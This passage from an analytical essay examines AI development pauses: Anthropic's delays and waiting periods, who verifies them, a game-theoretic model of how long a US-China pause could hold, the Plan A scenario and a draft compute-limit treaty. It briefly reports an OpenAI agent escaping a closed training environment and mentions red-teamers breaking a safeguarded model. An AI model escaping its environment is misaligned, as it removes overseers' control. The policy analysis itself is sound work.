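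All these estimates depend on generous assumptions about compliance. For the 60- to 90-day wait, Lifland assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Anthropic's 14-day promise covers only models that advance the frontier, and a rival that does not wait could reach each milestone first.

The two sets of estimates also rely on the same model of AI progress, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. When ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, changed one assumption in the model, about how quickly AI learns to judge which research has real value, the date when AI surpasses top human experts at virtually everything moved from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month shift is far larger than any delay in the table. The estimated delays may be more reliable than the dates, because an error in the starting forecast affects the dates both with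 and without a wait, but nobody has been able to test the delays.

Counting days also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. Six weeks of work by more than 100 people might prevent the theft of a model, even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later than they otherwise would. The modelling therefore weakens the claim that the delay slows the whole field more than it weakens the case for the delay itself.

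Other measures, such as a cap on the share of computing power a company may spend on improving capabilities, might slow research more directly. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) tentatively rates caps as equal to waiting periods or slightly better. It favours using both if politics allows, because a cap slows research at once while a waiting period does more in the long run.

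### Who can end each step

The new measures have the same weakness as many earlier moratoria: the people who want to resume can often decide when to do so.

| Step | What ends it | Outside verification | Cost of abandoning it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Better security and alignment, no earlier than January | Possible through embedded evaluators | Low, because it is due to end soon | Anthropic |
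| Anthropic's suspension of releases | Better filters against misuse | Anyone can see whether a new model is on sale, but not whether the filters are adequate | Criticism, set against new revenue | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days after training each model | Requires access to internal records | Low, because it is an experiment | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed legal waiting period | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency says so | Embedded evaluators | Breaking the law | Legislators and an agency |
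| OpenAI's proposed limits | Sufficient safeguards at each threshold | No checker named | No penalty named | Not specified |

Like the biologists at Asilomar, Anthropic judges the precautions for its own work. But colleagues at the meeting could challenge the biologists, who had no investors to satisfy. Embedded evaluators can verify what Anthropic does and report on it, which is an improvement on its earlier promises, but the company still decides whether to start training.

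Outsiders have already asked whether the delay is genuine. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a deception. Both were guessing, but evaluators could settle the question by publishing whether Anthropic had scheduled a training run for November and what it used its chips for instead.

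A waiting period is easier to verify if an outsider records when it starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of a model. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version for a specific purpose, such as countering a harmful model. The hash would prove when the wait began, but the auditor would still need internal records to confirm that nobody had used the model for other work.

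This scheme would let a company continue training during the wait. According to the post, also blocking training would let better methods accumulate unused, and capability could then jump suddenly when training resumed. Anthropic's pretraining delay carries some of that risk because the company's smaller-scale research continues.

Financial pressure on Anthropic has grown as well. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company went public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest public offering on record. Announcing a delay eleven days later suggests that Amodei was willing to disappoint new shareholders. But the suspension of releases is probably under more commercial pressure to end early than Anthropic's other two measures, because shareholders will want growth and the suspension withholds the company's newest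 products from most customers. The 14-day wait costs much less, so Anthropic could afford to keep it for years, but it also does little to slow the company down.

Public ownership may make it riskier for a company to mislead investors, because they can sue, but it would not stop Anthropic from openly changing its mind. OpenAI's September pause, by contrast, followed a specific failure, when an agent escaped from a closed training environment. OpenAI says the pause came at "a real competitive cost", which it now cites as a reason for shared rules.

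### The argument for stopping completely

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car. After the first essay, he thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50 km/h, but after the second he revised that to 85. He calculated that Anthropic's experiment would give people 84 more days before they lose control, assuming that six more generations of models remain until then and that no progress happens during the waits. Gould and Bostock's estimate for the same wait is less than half of that.

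Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent that, whatever its competitors do. He supports a position called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"), which the blogger Scott Alexander had recently argued against.

Lifland also wants a pause, but as the start of a negotiation. Under his plan, the United States would halt research on improving AI as soon as possible, to gain time and show other countries that it was serious, and then seek an international agreement. If that failed, development would resume as slowly as competition allowed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because he doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. If he is right, Amodei's plan would be too short even if every company followed it.

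In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes Anthropic's strategy. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a leading company's safety practices spread because recruits and customers reward them. Mowshowitz accepts that this sometimes works, but he considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the company speeds up a dangerous race in return for too little safety. He notes that Amodei concedes a company can encourage good practices without being in the lead. Mowshowitz still supports much of the proposed law, including the provision that federal rules would not override most stricter state ones.

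Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic with a hypothetical example. If AI has an 80 percent chance of going well when the careful company develops it quickly, and a 60 percent chance when a rival does, then the careful company would lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone.

That conclusion assumes that stopping would not change what anybody else did. If a general halt would raise the chance of success to 95 percent, stopping would be the better choice whenever the probability of it prompting such a halt was above 57 percent. If the rival's chance of success were 75 percent instead of 60, a probability above 25 percent would be enough. These numbers are invented, but they show that the case for continuing depends heavily on how much safer Anthropic is than its competitors, which Anthropic is poorly placed to judge.

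## How long an agreed international pause could hold

A government that pauses frontier AI has to worry that a rival could secretly continue and gain a decisive military or economic lead. San Francisco did not face this risk when it banned police facial recognition, because no other city was going to use the technology against it. Amodei has called for democratic governments to seek talks with China, but neither side would trust the other's assurance that it had stopped.

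Cheating would also get easier as the pause went on. Unless the agreement forbade it, companies would keep buying chips and building data centres. A country that broke the agreement in its third year could then move much faster than one that broke it in the first month.

### The shrinking response window

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled this problem in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In his example, one country's AI is six months behind the leading country's. The follower improves through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader. Its progress slows as it catches up because it has less left to copy, so it would need 12 months to close the gap if the leader stopped.

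If both countries pause and the follower then secretly resumes, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower overtakes it. The time it has to do this, called the response window, is 12 months at the start of the pause. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A secret programme that begins later therefore moves faster, and by month 24 the window has shrunk to 5.74 months. Inspectors who compared the two countries' declared models would still see the same gap as on the first day.

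A detection time that is short enough at first can therefore become too long as the pause continues. If inspectors always took ten months to uncover a violation, the leader could still respond to cheating that began on the first day, but a follower that started cheating a year into the pause would catch up in 8.61 months, before inspectors found out.

Whether governments comply depends on what they expect to gain. Gan gives each country a score for each outcome, before the cost of monitoring:

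- 2.5 if both countries comply.
- 3.2 if it cheats and the other country does not respond in time. The other country then gets 0.6.
- 1.0 if both countries race.

If a country discovers cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries end up with 1.0. A government that cheats therefore gets 3.2 if it goes undetected and 1.0 if it is caught in time, compared with 2.5 if it complies. Cheating stops being the better choice once the chance of detection within the window reaches about 32 percent, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5.

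More monitoring makes detection more likely, but no government will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. Complying is worth 1.5 more than racing, which, at the price Gan assumes, pays for enough monitoring to uncover a violation after 18 months on average. With that much monitoring, the chance of detection reaches the 32 percent needed to deter cheating after 6.89 months. If the window for detection is shorter than that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

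In symbols, the agreement can hold only while

ln(2.2 / 1.5) / *w* ≤ 1.5 / 27

where *w* is the response window in months. The left side is the monitoring that deterrence requires, measured in expected discoveries per month. It depends on how much better than a race successful cheating is (2.2) and how much better complying is (1.5). The right side is the most monitoring that both countries will pay for, given a cost of 27 per unit.

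| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Monitoring needed, in discoveries per month | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring | Better than a race (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes, barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

At month 18.9, the window shrinks to the critical 6.89 months. After that, both governments would rather race than pay for enough monitoring to deter each other.

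Governments might not cooperate even before then. If each expects the other to cheat, racing is still the best response, so the model shows when an agreement is possible rather than when governments would reach one. With a 32 percent chance of detection, 68 percent of attempts to cheat would succeed. Those odds deter a government that weighs them as the model assumes, but would not reassure one that considers a single successful breakout unacceptable.

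### What the 18.9 months depends on

The follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgements that Gan took from the AI Futures Project. He chose the growth rate of computing power, the scores and the cost of monitoring to illustrate the argument, and says no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and strategic control. The window shrinks under much weaker assumptions, whenever the follower can do some research of its own and its computing power keeps growing. The date when cooperation fails depends on all the other inputs, as his variations on the example show.

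| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

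Matched safety research makes cooperation safer. In Gan's model, it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 6.8 percent when both countries observe the pause. Complying becomes more attractive and cheating less so, and a window of 5.44 months is then enough.

If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation does not actually fail at month 31.8, because the example assumes a 36-month pause and by then a cheating follower could no longer catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries would need a window of almost 14 months, which they don't have even on the first day.

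The assumptions about danger matter at least as much. In the main example, the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent if both countries race. Gan's separate simulation of AI development puts it at 80 percent. At that level, a leader that discovered cheating would do better to keep pausing than to join a race that would probably end in disaster, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, but cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4. Threatening to restart is therefore a poor deterrent at the beginning of a pause if AI is as dangerous as the strongest supporters of a pause believe.

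The result also depends on treating a temporary lead as a victory. In the simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake a leader that waited the full 36 months. But the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, less than four months after restarting. If reaching that milestone first is what governments care about, the follower has much less reason to cheat, and the 18.9-month limit is too pessimistic.

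The benefits of a pause depend heavily on its length. In Gan's simulation, a 12-month pause by both countries cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent, and a 36-month pause cuts it to 2.3 percent. These figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the risk is 99 percent in a race and still 79 percent after a two-year pause.

### Plan A: pause for a while, then continue

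In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a US-China agreement in *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario written as a recommendation to governments rather than a prediction. In it, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group thinks people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but can't prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) explains a scenario he helped write. In it, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side can audit. In the early 2030s they gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. From about 2035 they hold it at the level of top human experts and use AI systems of that level, under heavy guard, to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. They start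 raising the ceiling again in 2040.

The plan's authors want to finish within a decade or two because they doubt that the agreement would last much longer. Alexander points out that the START nuclear treaties held for a few decades before expiring in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He gives three more reasons for not waiting too long:

- Each country might hide some chips. The project thinks inspectors could find 98.5 percent of them, but that a secret programme using the rest could produce a dangerous AI after somewhat more than a decade.
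- Chips and algorithms improve, so a model that now requires a data centre the size of a city might eventually need only a university's computers.
- Delay leaves people exposed for longer to dangers that AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

Hidden chips may be the least urgent of these. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* describes the project's modelling, in which a secret programme has about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. The programme would also struggle to use the legal expert-level AI for its research, because inspectors would monitor its use.

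A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's example. The comparison is rough, because Plan A has computing power growing by 25% to 100% a year from 2034, while Gan has it quadrupling each year. Slower growth would leave more time to respond. But Plan A would also make algorithms public and bring China much closer to the United States in computing power, and in Gan's model rivals have less time to respond when they are more evenly matched.

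Tom Davidson makes a related objection in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Under the plan, the world's AI computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make AI improve itself about five times faster if the restrictions failed. Self-improvement that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Companies would also have a stock of published algorithms that regulators had banned as too dangerous, and a cheat could start using them at once.

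The plan would put America's data centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada, within easy reach of the rival country, so that both sides would lose their computing power if the agreement collapsed. Davidson doubts that a government would carry out this threat. After catching the other side cheating, it would have to accept the destruction of its own data centres, and later of the factories and robots that could rebuild them. The cheating side might already have copied its best model elsewhere. Gan's deterrent, restarting one's own programme, is much easier to carry out, but it restarts the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

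Davidson suggests halting chip production first and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. Governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. He is not sure this is safer, because software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and more computing power could let companies build larger models whose reasoning people can read. He still thinks Plan A's basic logic is sound.

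### Why a fixed limit on computing weakens

If the number of chips stopped growing, the response window in Gan's model would stop shrinking. But software would continue to improve, so in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose restricting both computing power and research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence.

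The draft agreement would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit that several models existing in 2025 had already exceeded. The threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047 was a hundred times higher. International inspectors would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and smaller runs would need no approval. Anyone who owned more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so breaking the 10²⁴ limit with unmonitored chips would be impractical.

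That protection weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall to one twenty-seventh after three years. A developer who obeyed the 10²⁴ limit could then build a model as capable as one that had needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations when the agreement began, slightly more than the usual estimate for GPT-4. After a little over four years, the computing needed would have fallen a hundredfold. Training a model that once required the largest permitted run would then take about a week on 16 chips, with no inspector involved.

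Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven, which is roughly two years of normal progress. The threefold estimate comes from research published in 2024, before AI systems were doing much AI research, so the current rate may be faster.

Regulators could respond by lowering the limit every year, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues consider that undesirable even if possible, and propose instead banning research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. If the ban halved the pace of improvement, so that each threefold fall took two years, the hundredfold fall would take more than eight years instead of four.

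A research ban is much harder to police than a limit on chips. Inspectors can find a large data centre from its size and electricity use, but they can't easily tell what a scientist is thinking about. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. It acknowledges that restricting research is normally a bad idea. People who think the danger is exaggerated will find the ban so blunt that it makes the whole agreement unacceptable, while those who agree with the draft about the danger may see no other way to make a long pause last.

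The draft also has a weakness that helped end some of the police bans. The head of its technical body could lower the computing limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either country could therefore weaken the pause by refusing to approve any reduction and waiting for better algorithms to make the old limit meaningless.

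Scher and colleagues expect that a pause could last for decades, because they think making superintelligence safe may be very hard. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They also consider it an irresponsible gamble to rely on AI systems to do the safety research, as Plan A does, since those systems may be unsafe.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* expresses sympathy for a complete stop but says that even a well-run one would plausibly collapse within about a decade. It says people should prefer a stop if they think the agreement would be stable and that building more capable AI early on would do little for safety. The choice between a stop and Plan A therefore depends partly on how long rival governments can keep an agreement.

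### When should the pause end?

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for guidance in eight arms-control and environmental agreements. None specifies a finding or event that would end the agreement because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly explain how a country can leave when it has not.

Three of the eight agreements have ended. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, lasted about 14 years. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew, and the START treaties lasted about as long. All three restricted what rival great powers could build, as an AI pause would. Most of the other five restricted the strongest countries less. For example, the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, and no nuclear-armed country has joined the treaty that prohibits nuclear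 weapons.

On that record, a pause of five or ten years looks achievable, but one lasting many decades does not. The sample is small, though, and warships and missiles took years to build, whereas a country that broke an AI agreement might gain an advantage within months.

Finke compared seven ways to decide when an AI agreement should relax or end, and graded most of them on how accurately they would track the danger and how easily countries could verify them.

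| Exit condition | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | The restrictions may outlast the danger |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Companies can prepare to surge when it arrives |
| Withdrawal after "extraordinary events" | Low | Low | Countries dispute whether a withdrawal is legitimate |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Someone could stage an incident to prolong the pause |
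| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Any country whose membership is essential can prevent it |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Nobody agrees on how much is enough |
| Conditions that a new body writes later | Not graded | Not graded | The countries may not accept them |

The most accurate condition for ending a pause, progress on safety and preparedness, is also the hardest to write down. Governments could ask a council of experts whether the risk had fallen far enough, but they might not accept its answer. They could instead set a technical test, such as having paid testers try to make a model produce harmful output. In one study that Finke describes, no tester defeated a system on all ten test cases in about 3,000 hours of work. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A pause that depended on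 the first test could have ended too early.

A vague condition for ending the pause would leave governments and companies to argue about whether they had met it. Companies would have strong financial reasons to say they had, and supporters of the pause could disagree. England's fracking moratorium had the same problem, but a British government could settle the argument for the whole country. If the United States declared an AI pause over and China disagreed, no higher authority could settle the dispute, and each would have reason to restart before the other did. Finke notes that some people already see disagreement over how a pause would end as an obstacle to agreeing to one.

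The conditions in the 2025 draft are open to this kind of dispute. Scher and colleagues suggest a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. They leave the details for governments to negotiate. The consensus is especially easy to contest because each side can choose which experts to count.

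Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which an organisation would propose precise conditions for relaxing the limits. If the countries had not accepted any after five years, they could extend the pause for two years or let it end. Any country could leave earlier because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken roughly that long, so the remaining countries would have some warning if an outsider began to catch up.

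This plan would let governments wait to define safety until they knew enough to do so. But it works like a sunset clause. A country that wanted to resume could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension, without having to argue that AI had become safe. Knowing this from the first day, it could spend five years preparing. If the countries agreed at the outset that the limits would continue until they accepted new conditions, refusing to agree would no longer end the pause.

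### What if nobody lifts it?

A pause that continued until everyone agreed to end it might never end. Under the 2025 draft, the United States and China would each have to approve a higher computing limit. Either could block an increase for reasons unrelated to safety, for example because it was falling behind economically and did not want its rival's AI to improve. Companies that sold older models might also want to keep newer ones off the market. Finke warns that people may spend money to keep an agreement in place even after safe development has become possible.

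Temporary restrictions have become permanent before. The Non-Proliferation Treaty initially ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Few people regret that, because nuclear weapons did not become safer in the meantime. American moratoria on new nuclear plants are a more worrying comparison, since some are still in force after about fifty years because the waste repository they require does not exist.

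The conditions for ending an AI pause could be just as hard to meet. If Amodei is right that researchers can learn little about the dangers of stronger models by studying weak ones, a strict pause would prevent the research needed to end it. The 2025 draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations and other approved work, which would help if officials were willing to use them. Plan A avoids the problem by letting AI reach the level of top human experts before the pause, but this means creating more dangerous systems first.

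A permanent pause could do great harm. Alexander supports Plan A but thinks that preventing technological progress has historically been among the worst bets a society can make, and that it can trap a civilisation in pessimism and poverty. In his view, the danger from AI falls as researchers have more time to work on safety, while the danger from everything AI might have prevented keeps growing, so at some point further delay does more harm than good. He thinks that point is decades away rather than centuries, but nobody has good evidence for the date. Accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, reject the premise that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity, according to Semafor, so for them even Plan A's delay is far too long.

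The enforcement system might also remain in place after it was no longer needed. Governments would have to track chips, inspect data centres and monitor researchers, and an authoritarian leader could misuse those powers. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think having no agreement would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would then control the first superintelligence. That comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is close. If it were fifty years away, the world would have accepted decades of surveillance to prevent something nobody could yet build.
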